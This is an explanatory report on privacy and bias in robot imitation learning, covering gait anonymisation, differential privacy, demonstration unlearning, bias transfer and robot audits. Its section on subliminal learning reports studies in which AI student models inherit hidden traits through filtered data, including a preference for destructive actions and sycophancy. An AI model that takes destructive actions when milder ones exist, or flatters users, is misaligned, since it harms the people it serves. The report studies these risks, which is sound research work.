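GaitProtector alters the outlines of walkers. It uses a video-generating model to find a version of the walk that recognisers place far from the real walker and close to a chosen target person. On the CASIA-B dataset, it cut the rank-1 accuracy of three recognisers from 89.6 to 15.0 per cent, from 85.9 to 13.3 per cent and from 86.1 to 31.7 per cent. The test used 120 pairs of recordings, with 15 people to protect and two targets.

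Duan and colleagues measured usefulness on a separate set of clinical recordings, where the accuracy of software that screens for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, fell from 91.4 to 74.2 per cent. A cruder method that distorts the edges of the outline hid people better on CASIA-B, with an average rank-1 identification accuracy of 5 per cent, but it cut scoliosis screening accuracy to 59.3 per cent. The accuracy that remains after protection is useful to a clinic, but it also means that a protected recording still reveals information about the health of a demonstrator who never agreed to a medical test.

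The recognisers also mistook the protected walker for the target 47.5 per cent of the time on average, so GaitProtector could shift suspicion onto a real person. Duan and colleagues recommend using consenting or synthetic targets. The method is slow, taking about three minutes to protect 30 frames. It also produces outlines rather than the joint positions that a motion tracking policy needs.

### Weak points in the tests

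The "adaptive" attacker that Duan and colleagues describe only turns grey pixels back to black or white. It does not train on protected walks, the attack that did the most damage to MIRAGE, so the 15.0 per cent figure may be too optimistic.

Many defences have been tested only against attackers who take no account of them. This was true of 26 of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, while 11 tested only attackers who adapt to the defence and five tested both. Only seven papers covered full-body motion. The median number of participants was 61, so many studies may have been too small to include the people with the most unusual movements. Forty-two papers tried to prevent recognition, but only six dealt with health, so a recording that no longer identifies a demonstrator could still show their limp.

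A developer who buys or downloads an anonymiser should train a recogniser to identify people from its output, and report the result for the most exposed person as well as the average. The developer should then train the robot on the same output to see whether the robot can still do the task. Anyone who removes signs of ethnicity should first decide how to keep the group labels needed to test for bias later.

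### Limiting what training can retain

Even if the hospital never releases the recordings, the policy may reveal information about them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained policies for a robot arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. They then ran a membership attack, which uses how well a policy predicts the actions in a recording to infer whether that recording was in the training data. They scored the attack by the chance that it rates a demonstration from the training data as more likely to belong there than one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 1.000 on two kinds of policy and 0.780 on a third. An attacker who already has a recording could use such a test to find out whether the demonstrator took part.

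Differential privacy limits this by making the training result depend very little on any one contributor. Let D be the data with the porter in it, D′ the same data without him, and M the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible policies, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Suppose that 1 per cent of policies trained without the porter would happen to walk like him. With ε = 1, training on him could raise that to at most 2.7 per cent. With ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee says nothing useful. Engineers usually get the guarantee by capping how much each contributor can change the policy at each step and adding random noise, and they often allow a tiny probability that the bound fails.

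A differential privacy guarantee has to cover all the clips a person contributes, rather than each clip separately. If it covers one clip at ε = 0.1 and a porter supplied 200 clips, his own ε could be as high as 200 × 0.1 = 20. His data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

The same problem arises when engineers add noise to a trajectory directly. Suppose independent noise shifts a measurement of the porter's leg by about 5 centimetres in every frame. An attacker who averages 100 frames reduces the error to about 0.5 centimetres (5 ÷ √100). The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole trajectory and all the trajectories from the same person.

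A privacy guarantee also has to cover every revealing measurement. MetaGuard, an earlier system for virtual reality, gives a sound ε guarantee for body measurements such as height and arm span but does not protect rotations. When Nair and colleagues trained their recogniser on movement protected by MetaGuard, it still identified 96.3 per cent of players, compared with 96.5 per cent without protection.

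Person-level privacy degrades a policy least when there are many contributors, because the noise must be large enough to hide any one of them. One porter among fifty supplies 2 per cent of the data, while one contributor among 12,000 supplies less than 0.01 per cent. A company that wants to copy one expert can't use this kind of privacy, because a policy that barely depends on him can't reproduce what makes him good. It also doesn't hide habits that most of the porters share, or stop a motion tracking policy from copying a recording that someone gives it later. MetaGuard's results concern recordings, so they don't show how well a robot would learn under a guarantee that covers each demonstrator.

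### Restricting release

For data too sensitive to publish, Ibragimov and colleagues suggest controlled access, in which researchers apply for the data and accept conditions on its use and security. This prevents casual misuse, but it slows down honest researchers and relies on recipients to follow the conditions. If a recipient leaks the data, the hospital that shared it may never find out.

Nair and colleagues propose showing people only masked movement and restricting precise movement to computers in a protected environment. The hospital could publish masked clips and run outside engineers' training code on its own machines. The engineers would receive a policy but no recordings, though the hospital should run a membership attack on the policy before releasing it.

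The developer can also keep the policy on its own servers, where customers send observations and receive actions. The developer could then replace the policy if the porter withdraws, which is impossible once customers have downloaded a copy. But this does not prevent membership attacks, because an attacker may need only the actions the policy returns.

Developers can also restrict what a released policy will do. In *RedirectMimic*, Wang and Shi (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 robot not to raise a hand more than 20 centimetres above the shoulder, even when the movement it was copying included this. They rewarded it for following an edited version of the movement with the arm lowered. This reduced the forbidden movement from 73.7 to 2.7 per cent of attempts, while only removing the reward for copying the arm left it at 58.9 per cent.

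A similar edit might stop a robot from performing an athlete's famous celebration. It would be much harder to apply to the porter's walk, which involves every step and has no single pose to forbid. Someone who downloaded the edited policy could also try to train the movement back in.

Provenance marks help trace a recording after release but do not hide the identity of the person recorded. The hospital could shift the porter's recorded joint positions by a millimetre or two in a secret pattern that differs for each recipient. If a copy turned up online, the pattern would identify the company that had received that version. Smoothing, anonymisation or retargeting might remove a mark that survives file copying, and a robot's tracking errors could obscure it. Before relying on a mark, the hospital should train a policy on marked recordings and check whether it can still find the pattern in the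 robot's movement.

A membership attack can serve a similar purpose without a mark. If the porter has his own copy of the recording, he might use such an attack to show that a company trained on it. But the trace that helps him prove this could also let a stranger find out that he took part.

### Removing a person afterwards

When the porter withdraws, the obvious remedy is to delete his demonstrations and retrain the policy from scratch. Retraining a large policy takes a lot of compute, so engineers have looked for ways to edit the existing one.

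Li and colleagues show that an edit can correct a robot's behaviour, and so appear to have worked, while the policy still holds clear evidence of the deleted demonstrations. Thirty of their 130 demonstrations taught the robot arm to release the cup in the wrong place and knock it over. One type of policy trained on all 130 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. An edit that steered it towards good actions at the point where the bad demonstrations went wrong raised this to 18 of 20, close to the 20 of 20 for a policy retrained without them. But the membership attack on the edited policy still scored 1.000, compared with an average of 0.639 for retrained policies.

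Another edit, gradient ascent, trains the policy to predict the deleted actions badly. In one case it lowered the attack's score to that of a retrained policy, but the robot then succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials. When Li and colleagues repeated the edit on two other policies trained in the same way, the attack still worked. They also compared their edited policies of this type with 19 retrained ones, and every edited policy was noticeably different from them. The deleted data showed a faulty behaviour that the researchers had recorded themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an edit can remove one person's style.

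Removing a demonstrator's influence is harder if the robot keeps learning while it works. Suppose a porter teaches it to take the left-hand corridor, and a nurse later corrects how it moves there. Her corrections depend on what he taught it, so deleting only his data may leave some of his influence behind.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested ways to remove one user's influence from a robot in two simulated tasks, with computer programs as the users. They could rerun the robot's history without that user and compare the result with that of each removal method. When users corrected the robot by taking over completely, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order matched the rerun to within the random variation between runs. Mixing the remaining data and retraining in one pass did not, because it lost the order of the sessions.

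No method fully worked when users only nudged the robot. The recorded action is then a blend:

a = (1 − α)·a_robot + α·a_user

With α = 0.3, 70 per cent of each correction is the robot's own action, which already reflects what the removed user taught it, so the other users' recordings also contain his habits.

Continuing to train a robot without a user does not fully remove that user's influence either. In one test, the removed user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, which raised its use of that gap by 66 percentage points. After eight more rounds of training by users who preferred the other gap, 10 points of that increase remained because the robot was still training on the removed user's stored corrections. Deleting those corrections as well reduced the effect to 1 point.

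A hospital that wants to honour withdrawals should therefore plan for them before training begins. It needs to label every demonstration with a code for the person who made it, and keep the order and random settings of each training session. After removing someone's data, it should test how the robot behaves and whether a membership attack can still detect that the data was used. Pathak and Krishna warn that the training log is itself a privacy risk, since it contains the removed person's corrections. Once the hospital has rebuilt the policy, it should delete that log and every saved version of the policy trained on that person's data.

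## Tracing how bias in demonstrations enters a policy

Anonymising the porter's recordings doesn't change how he treats people in them. If he gives way to visitors of one ethnic group more often than to visitors of another, a robot can learn that difference without learning anything that identifies him.

Demonstrations can make a policy biased in four main ways. The demonstrators may treat groups differently. The data may contain few or no examples of some people. Something the robot observes may act as a proxy for ethnicity or another protected attribute. The recording equipment or instructions may change how the demonstrators behave.

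### A taxonomy of bias in robot learning

The survey *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) sorts bias by whether it arises in the data, in the model, during use (which the survey calls implementation), or in the structure of society. It lists nine sources of bias, and the table applies each one to the hospital.

| Source of bias | Where it arises | Example in the hospital |
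|---|---|---|
| Representation | Data | Recording only at a site that serves one district |
| Measurement | Data | Recording healthy volunteers, then using the robot among patients |
| Sampling | Data | Recording only on weekday mornings |
| Historical | Data, society | Accurately recording staff who have long treated one group worse |
| Aggregation | Data, model | Applying the passing distance that suits most people to wheelchair users |
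| Algorithmic | Model | Turning a small difference in the data into a large one |
| Evaluation | Model, use | Testing the robot for collisions but not for whom it cuts off |
| Developers' | Model, society | Writing a rule that keeps the robot farther from women |
| Societal | Use, society | Letting the robot learn from prejudiced users after it starts work |

These categories overlap, as the survey acknowledges. In one of its examples, *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) examines a published method for deciding how close a robot may come to people. The method uses each person's gender, distance and relationship to the robot, and its rules never allow close interaction with a woman. The robot learns from people's reactions, but this adjusts only the part of the model that deals with relationships, so a woman who wanted the robot to come closer could never teach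 it to do so. The survey classifies this as evaluation bias, although it looks more like a choice by the developers.

Hurtado and colleagues present the method as evidence that robots can learn bias from biased demonstrations, but the evidence is weak because people wrote the offending rule by hand. Much of the survey's discussion of robots also consists of scenarios rather than measurements, so the case for bias transfer rests largely on reasoning about how training works.

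### When demonstrators treat groups differently

Suppose a porter and a visitor often reach a narrow doorway at the same time. In the recordings, porters give way to visitors from group A 60 per cent of the time and to visitors from group B 40 per cent of the time.

Behavioural cloning tries to match the demonstrator's probability of taking each action in each situation, P(action | situation). Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, show that minimising the usual loss amounts to the same thing. If the policy gives way to group A with probability q, its average loss for that group is

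−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

For group A, the loss is smallest when the policy gives way with probability q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673. For group B, the best value is q = 0.4. A policy that gave way to everyone half the time would have a loss of 0.693 for each group, so training would push it towards the unequal treatment in the demonstrations.

How much this affects visitors depends on how the robot turns probabilities into actions. If it samples from them, it gives way to group A 60 per cent of the time and to group B 40 per cent, which keeps the 20-point gap. If it always takes the more likely action, it gives way to everyone in group A and nobody in group B, a gap of 100 points. But if the porters had given way to group A 90 per cent of the time and to group B 70 per cent, the same rule would make the robot give way to everyone, and the gap would disappear.

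A small dataset can also show a gap in how two groups are treated that does not reflect prejudice. Suppose a porter gives way to both groups half the time, and the recordings show 50 meetings with each. In more than a third of such datasets, the two rates will differ by at least 10 percentage points by chance alone. Behavioural cloning cannot distinguish this kind of chance gap from a habit.

Someone inspecting the demonstrations should therefore compare how often porters give way, how much room they leave and how fast they pass, and list the number of meetings beside each figure. The comparison should be between similar situations, because a porter carrying glasses may behave differently from one with empty hands.

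Cleaning the data for quality could make the bias worse. Belkhale and colleagues found that less consistent actions often went with worse policies in several datasets recorded from people, which gives developers a reason to prefer consistent demonstrators. But a porter who never gives way to group B is more consistent than one who gives way 40 per cent of the time, so selecting for consistency could favour the more biased porter.

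### When some people are missing from the data

A policy can also treat a group badly because the data contains too little about it. Suppose porters pass 95 per cent of people at 1.0 metre and leave 1.5 metres for the other 5 per cent, who need more room because they walk unsteadily. The robot's sensors can't tell the two groups apart, and training minimises the squared error in the passing distance d:

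0.95(d − 1.0)² + 0.05(d − 1.5)²

The minimum is at the weighted average, 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.025 metres. Most people get 2.5 centimetres more than the porters gave them, while those who need extra room get 47.5 centimetres less. The average error is under 5 centimetres, so a developer who looked only at that figure might think the robot had learned well.

If the robot instead learned the whole range of distances and sampled from it, it would leave 1.5 metres for a random 5 per cent of people, whether or not they needed it. If the recordings included no unsteady people, it would pass everyone at 1.0 metre.

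Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When a teacher uses information that the learner can't see, the learner ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour across all the situations that look the same to it. That is why the policy in their row-of-doors example chose among three doors at random.

Better sensors would help only if the data contained enough examples. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, point out that current methods treat every part of a dataset as equally important by default. If most of the data shows a person reaching a goal and only a little shows them avoiding an obstacle, training puts more emphasis on reaching the goal. In the hospital, a few seconds of passing a wheelchair could have very little influence on the policy compared with hours of walking down an empty corridor.

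Prejudice can create such a gap. If a porter takes another corridor whenever people from group B are waiting in the usual one, there will be few recordings of him near them. Comparing how he treats the two groups at close range would miss this, so an inspector should also check which routes he chose and who was there when he turned away.

A group can also be missing from the tests. *Feminist Perspective on Robot Learning Processes* (Hurtado and Mejía, 2022) cites robot navigation experiments that included no women. Those experiments could not have revealed whether the robot treated women worse.

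### When a proxy stands in for ethnicity

If the robot can't observe which group a visitor belongs to, averaging removes the difference in how often it gives way to each group at the doorway. With equal numbers in each group, it would give way to everyone half the time. However, the robot may observe something that correlates with group membership.

Suppose 80 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A wear a certain style of clothing. The porters respond to which group a person belongs to, but the robot can see only what the person is wearing. Of the people who wear the style, 89 per cent belong to group B, so the recordings show porters giving way to 42 per cent of those who wear it and 56 per cent of everyone else. A robot that copies those rates gives way to about 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B.

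| What the robot observes | Gap if it samples | Gap if it takes the likelier action |
|---|---|---|
| The group | 20 points | 100 points |
| The style of dress | 10 points | 70 points |
| Neither | 0 points | 0 points |

The proxy preserves half the gap when the robot samples its actions. If the robot instead always takes the likelier action, it never gives way to anyone in that style of dress, including members of group A whom the porters would have treated better.

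People may not notice a proxy. Londoño and colleagues argue that a policy trained on people's paths through a space could encode gender even if nobody watching those paths could tell men from women. They did not measure this, but it is plausible, since software can sometimes guess ethnicity from motion data better than chance. An inspector who looks only for suspicious labels or clothing could miss such a proxy.

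Ethnicity can also stand in for a reason that the recording leaves out. Suppose a ward phones the porter to say which patients feel unwell, and he gives way to 80 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others. During the recording, two thirds of the patients from group A are unwell and one third of those from group B. He therefore gives way to 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, the same figures as before, although he applies the same rule to everybody. A robot that sees the patients but doesn't hear the phone calls could learn to favour group A and keep doing so when both groups are equally unwell.

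In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim point out that behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that all the information the expert used to choose actions was observed. This assumption may not hold when there are hidden causes, so inspecting the data includes asking demonstrators why they acted as they did.

Removing everything that correlates with ethnicity may create new bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, and in tests on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray datasets, that removing demographic information from a model's internal representation can have this effect. Some of that information is necessary when the right answer differs between groups. The tests did not include robots, but the passing-distance example has a similar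 structure, in that the robot gives unsteady walkers too little room because it can't detect that they need more.

### When the recording set-up shapes behaviour

Demonstrators respond to the equipment as well as the task. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices to control a simulated robot hand and put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand's real shape, six saw coloured points at its fingertips and joints, and six saw the same points with colour only on the thumb and index finger. Each group made 600 attempts, of which 320, 352 and 441 succeeded, respectively.

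The researchers then trained policies on equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each group. When the policies observed the scene through a depth camera, the one trained on demonstrations from people who saw a coloured thumb and index finger was the weakest of the three, with 46.3 per cent success within 400 steps. When the policies instead observed the positions of points on the hand, the same group's demonstrations produced the strongest policy, with 57.3 per cent success, but it was only one percentage point ahead of the next.

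The study had six people in each group and large differences between individuals, so it can't show precisely how much the display mattered. It also provides no evidence about ethnicity. But it gives a reason to treat a recording as evidence of how someone acted with particular equipment, not simply of how they act in general.

Keeping only successful demonstrations can introduce another imbalance. Among the novices who saw the real hand, the success rate averaged 53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points. A novice one standard deviation above the average would contribute about 79 of their 100 attempts, and a novice one standard deviation below it only about 27. If a hand tracker worked less well for some people's hands, those people's way of doing the task would have less influence on the policy.

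Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab's *Research Project Outcomes* quotes the researcher Sloane as saying that assumptions embedded in the validation of motion capture systems can carry bias into everyday devices. If a system measured some bodies less accurately, a robot trained on its data would copy the errors as though they were part of those people's movements.

The porter may also be more polite than usual because he knows the camera is on. His recordings would then understate his prejudice, and the robot could treat visitors better than he does. An inspector should find out what the demonstrators saw, what instructions they received, who was watching, and which attempts the team discarded.

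### What inverse reinforcement learning changes

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the porter's behaviour into an estimate of what he values. A common version assumes that people choose the better option more often, but not always. If someone gives way with probability p, the estimated reward for giving way, compared with going first, is

r = log(p / (1 − p))

For group A this is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, and for group B it is about −0.41. The estimated reward function therefore rewards giving way to group A and penalises giving way to group B. A robot that always maximised this reward would widen the 20-point gap to 100 points, like the behavioural cloning robot that always took the likelier action. A robot that acted as randomly as the porters would reproduce their rates of 60 and 40 per cent.

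The reward also applies in places that the porters never visited. If it included a penalty for being near group B, a robot in a new building might take a long detour to avoid people in that group, even though no demonstration showed such a detour.

However, engineers choose what the reward can depend on. If it depends only on travel time and the distance to the nearest person, it can't express a preference for one group. Adding location could let such a preference back in by proxy, because the learned reward might be lower in the area where group B usually waits.

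*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sets out conditions under which behavioural cloning can match an expert, then extends them so that inverse reinforcement learning can outperform the expert by using knowledge about the form of the reward. "Outperform" means scoring higher on the reward, so this helps visitors only if the reward describes good treatment. If the reward favoured avoiding group B, a robot could outperform the porter by being better at avoiding them.

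### Is copied bias inevitable?

Authors disagree about how certain it is that a policy will inherit its demonstrators' biases. The impact statement of *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) describes a method that "by design, inherits any biases" of its demonstrators, whereas Jarrett and colleagues described inheriting bias only as a risk.

Biased demonstrations can produce a biased policy, but only under certain conditions. For a robot to copy porters' unequal treatment of two groups of visitors at a doorway, it must observe each visitor's group or a proxy for it, have enough examples to learn the difference, and be physically able to act on it. Nothing else in its training or control must cancel the difference. If any of these conditions fails, the gap may shrink or vanish. For example, if porters give way to one group 90 per cent of the time and to the other 70 per cent,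 a robot that always takes the likelier action will give way to both groups every time.

"Inherits" can also understate the problem, because the robot may be far more biased than its demonstrators, or become biased even when they followed the same rule for everyone. A developer therefore can't predict exactly how biased the policy will be from how prejudiced the porters are.

The strong claim is still a sensible starting assumption for plain behavioural cloning with a camera. The camera records skin colour, clothing and much else that correlates with ethnicity. A large network can use all of it, and training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the porter's next action.

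### Culturally specific gestures and distances

Some differences in how people treat each other are matters of manners. Hurtado and colleagues note that the norms a robot should follow can vary with context, location and culture. They consider a difference in treatment acceptable if there is an adequate reason. For example, a robot may reasonably move at a different speed around older people because of physical differences, but they see no such reason to change its speed according to race. Londoño and colleagues similarly distinguish "explainable" discrimination, which has a justification, from "unexplainable" discrimination, which does not.

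This test is harder to apply to ethnically sensitive demonstrations, because the same movement can have different reasons. If the porter leaves extra room for visitors from group B, he may be avoiding them, or he may have learned that many of them prefer more space. The recorded path may not show which, so the developer has to ask the porter and, more importantly, the visitors.

Copying a custom is most likely to show respect when the custom comes from the community where the robot will work and the robot follows it with everyone there. If staff at a hospital in Japan greet all visitors with a bow, a robot there can do the same without guessing anyone's ethnicity. It can also respond to the person in front of it, for instance by stopping when someone steps back.

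The same bow becomes a stereotype if a robot in another country reserves it for visitors whom it classifies as Japanese from camera images. Some of them will be from elsewhere, and others may find the gesture insulting. Even an accurate generalisation about a group can be wrong for individual members. Suppose group A prefers an average distance of 1.0 metres and group B an average of 1.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each group. If preferences follow a bell curve, about a quarter of group B would like the robot to come closer than group A's average. A robot that set its distance by ethnicity would stand too far from many of these people, and it would have to classify everyone by ethnicity.

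Copying can also go wrong. If half the demonstrators bow and half offer a hand, a policy that minimises squared error may learn a shallow bow with a half-raised arm, which nobody demonstrated. Retargeting can lose the part of a gesture that makes it polite, for example when a robot with fixed wrists can't turn its palm. The demonstration itself may be wrong if an actor misunderstands another culture's greeting.

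A developer should record where each demonstrated custom applies, who uses it with whom, and what it means to them. People from the relevant community should check both the original recording and the robot's version. Leaving out all customs would also bias the robot, because it would then follow the manners of whichever group supplied most of the demonstrations.

### When filtered data still carries a trait

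Research on language models suggests that filtering demonstrations can fail to prevent bias when the demonstrator is another AI model. For example, an engineer might delete every recording in which a porter meets a visitor, leaving only empty corridors, and the policy could still inherit the bias.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything other than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training, although its training data never mentioned them.

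Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting as the same network. In that case, training the student to match the teacher's output on any subject can move its internal settings towards the teacher's, and the student may also acquire the teacher's preference. They did not find the effect between models that started from different random settings.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the details of training. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a network instead of changing the whole network. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about preferences before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the question came with the same standard instructions used in training, and in 12.9 per cent without those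 instructions. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a trait can pass from teacher to student without LoRA or a shared starting point. Pythia-160M, a small model, picked up a preference even when they trained the whole network instead of using LoRA. The trait also passed between models with different starting points, training data, sizes and designs, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting point and the order of their training data, 19 per cent exceeded the whole comparison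 group, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

They also found that the preference slightly changed how often the teacher used particular numbers, which may be how the preference was passed on. New lists that matched those frequencies but were otherwise random kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in another family. No single list would look suspicious to an inspector, because the pattern exists only across the whole dataset.

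The experiment closest to imitation learning, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), used records of actions. A teacher model learned to prefer deleting things even when milder options were available. It then carried out unrelated, safe tasks, and the researchers removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar. Student models trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

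Part of that increase came from the format of the records, which taught students to commit to an action quickly. Even students of a teacher trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions chose a destructive one 6.9 per cent of the time. The results also varied from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across three training runs. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the preference to the students. One possibility is that the filter, which removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's records, left a pattern in the rest.

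Choosing among existing examples can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores pairs of answers by how much a biasing instruction changes a teacher model's preference between them. Subsets selected this way passed on traits such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), even to different student models.

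None of these experiments used a physical robot, a human demonstrator or an ethnic prejudice. The porter and the robot did not start from the same network, so the strongest form of the effect does not apply to his recordings. It becomes relevant if a company trains one policy on his recordings and uses that policy to generate demonstrations for a second. Removing every visitor from the generated demonstrations might not remove what the first policy learned about visitors, especially if both policies started from the same network. Anyone inspecting such demonstrations should trace them back to the people who trained the first policy.

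## Testing and correcting a policy for inherited bias

Before the delivery robot starts work, the engineer needs to know whether it treats some visitors worse than others. To find out, she has to put different people in its way and measure what it does. She can't tell from the porters' recordings alone, because training can shrink or enlarge a difference in the demonstrations, or create a new one.

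### Designing the comparison

The engineer should choose which groups and outcomes to compare before she sees any results, or she may report whichever difference looks largest. The groups should include combinations, such as older women from group B, because acceptable averages for older people and for women can hide bad treatment of older women.

Whether a policy seems fair can depend on what the engineer measures. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes fairness in actions from fairness in their outcomes. An admissions policy is fair in its actions if applicants with the same test score have the same chance of admission, whatever their gender. It is fair in its outcomes if they also have the same chance of graduating with honours. A robot that stops for two seconds at every doorway treats all visitors alike, but a wheelchair user who needs five seconds to get through will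 still find it in the way. The engineer should therefore record how often the robot gives way, how much room it leaves, how long each person waits and how often it blocks or touches someone.

Everything else about the encounter should stay the same, including the doorway, the load, the lighting, the robot's speed and the moment the person appears. Hired testers can walk the same route in the same clothes, in random order, starting on a timer. A second round in their own clothes would show whether the robot reacts to clothing as a proxy. In simulation, the engineer can change a single body's skin colour and nothing else, though that would miss any bias that works through gait or clothing.

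In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms in this way. In 2,127 simulated scenes, they varied an object's colour, the camera angle or the camera distance, and kept the other visual features at standard values. They also checked that the object was clearly visible in each scene. An audit with people needs the same check, because if a pillar hides a tester from the robot, its behaviour towards that tester isn't evidence about prejudice either way.

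### How many encounters an audit needs

Suppose the robot really gives way to group A 55 per cent of the time and to group B 45 per cent. The engineer runs 30 encounters with each group. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 30 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 30) ≈ 0.13

so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. She has roughly a one in eight chance of detecting the ten-point gap. If she does get a statistically significant result, the measured gap will be at least 25 points, which greatly exaggerates the real one.

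To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she needs about this many encounters with each group:

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

| Robot gives way to A and B | Gap | Encounters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 390 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 1,570 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. At five minutes per encounter, the ten-point test would take 65 hours.

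These figures assume that the encounters are independent. If one tester from each group walked through the doorway 390 times, the engineer would learn mostly about those two people and very little about their groups. With 20 testers per group and 20 walks each, a correlation of just 0.05 between the robot's responses to the same person would make each group's 400 walks only as informative as about 205 independent ones.

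Detecting a difference in passing distance takes fewer trials. If passing distance varies with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, about 63 encounters per group would usually reveal a difference of 10 centimetres. Detecting a difference in collision rates takes far more trials because collisions are rare. A robot that touches nobody in 390 encounters could still have a true collision rate of nearly 0.8 per cent.

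Chance also affects summary scores. Liu and colleagues report a bias coefficient, which is the standard deviation of the success rate divided by its average. If a robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time with one colour and 40 per cent with another, the coefficient would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. For π0, a robot model they trained on scripted demonstrations, the coefficient was 38 per cent for colour and 85 per cent for camera position. They ran each scene only five times. If those runs varied independently, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 41 per cent for colour and 68 per cent for camera position. The camera result is therefore more convincing, although Liu and colleagues also found that the robots did best with strongly saturated colours, which is harder to attribute to chance.

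### What audits have found

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) ran the largest audit of how a robot treats different people entirely in simulation. Their paper, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested CLIPort, an imitation-learning system that moves objects on a table in response to written commands. CLIPort uses CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions.

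In each trial, the researchers put two blocks on the table, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face. They then told the robot to pack a certain block into a box, using 62 commands that included "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and the same sentence with "criminal". The photographs showed 597 people who had consented to research use and had classified their own race and sex. Over 1.3 million trials, the robot put the blocks in the box at these rates:

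| Person in the photograph | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| White | 49.0% | 44.5% |
| Latino or Latina | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| Black | 46.5% | 37.5% |

The average gap between men and women is about 7 points, although the paper's text rounds the two rates to 50 and 40 per cent. Of the 28 pairwise comparisons between the eight groups, 27 were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With this many trials, even a one-point gap is significant, so the sizes of the gaps matter more than how many are significant.

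Results for single commands are easier to interpret than an average over all of them, because the average mixes compliments with insults. With its choices for "person block" as the baseline, the robot picked Black men about 10 per cent more often than white men for "criminal", and Latino men about 10 per cent more often than white men for "janitor". It was less likely to pick women of any ethnicity for "doctor".

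Equal rates would not have made the "criminal" command acceptable, since nobody can identify a criminal from a photograph. Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should refuse, and they count a trial as a success if it does nothing. CLIPort did nothing in 33 per cent of trials, but in some of these it may have failed to find a match rather than refused. A robot that was switched off would score 100 per cent, so an audit that counts inaction as success also needs to measure whether the robot can do its job.

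In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested tasks closer to the porter's. They gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, unfinished sentences about a robot's decision, each with a description of a person inserted, such as "a German person". The descriptions covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. The researchers then calculated the probability of each permitted ending, such as "close", "moderate" or "far".

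| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust as a workmate | Blind and paralysed people | Black people and several nationalities, among others |
| Person would prefer the robot to keep far away | Autistic people | Jewish people and atheists |
| High security risk | Iraqi people (probability about 0.5) | Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people (0.7 or more) |
| Low rescue priority | White people, able-bodied people and cisgender men, among others (0.7 or more) | Cisgender men (0.7 or more) |

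The rescue results were less favourable to groups that usually have more social power, so the models did not consistently favour those groups. Some of the other differences are smaller than they look in the table. Mistral gave "low trust" a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, and a slight change was enough to make it the most likely answer. As in the doorway example, a robot that always acts on the most likely answer would magnify those differences.

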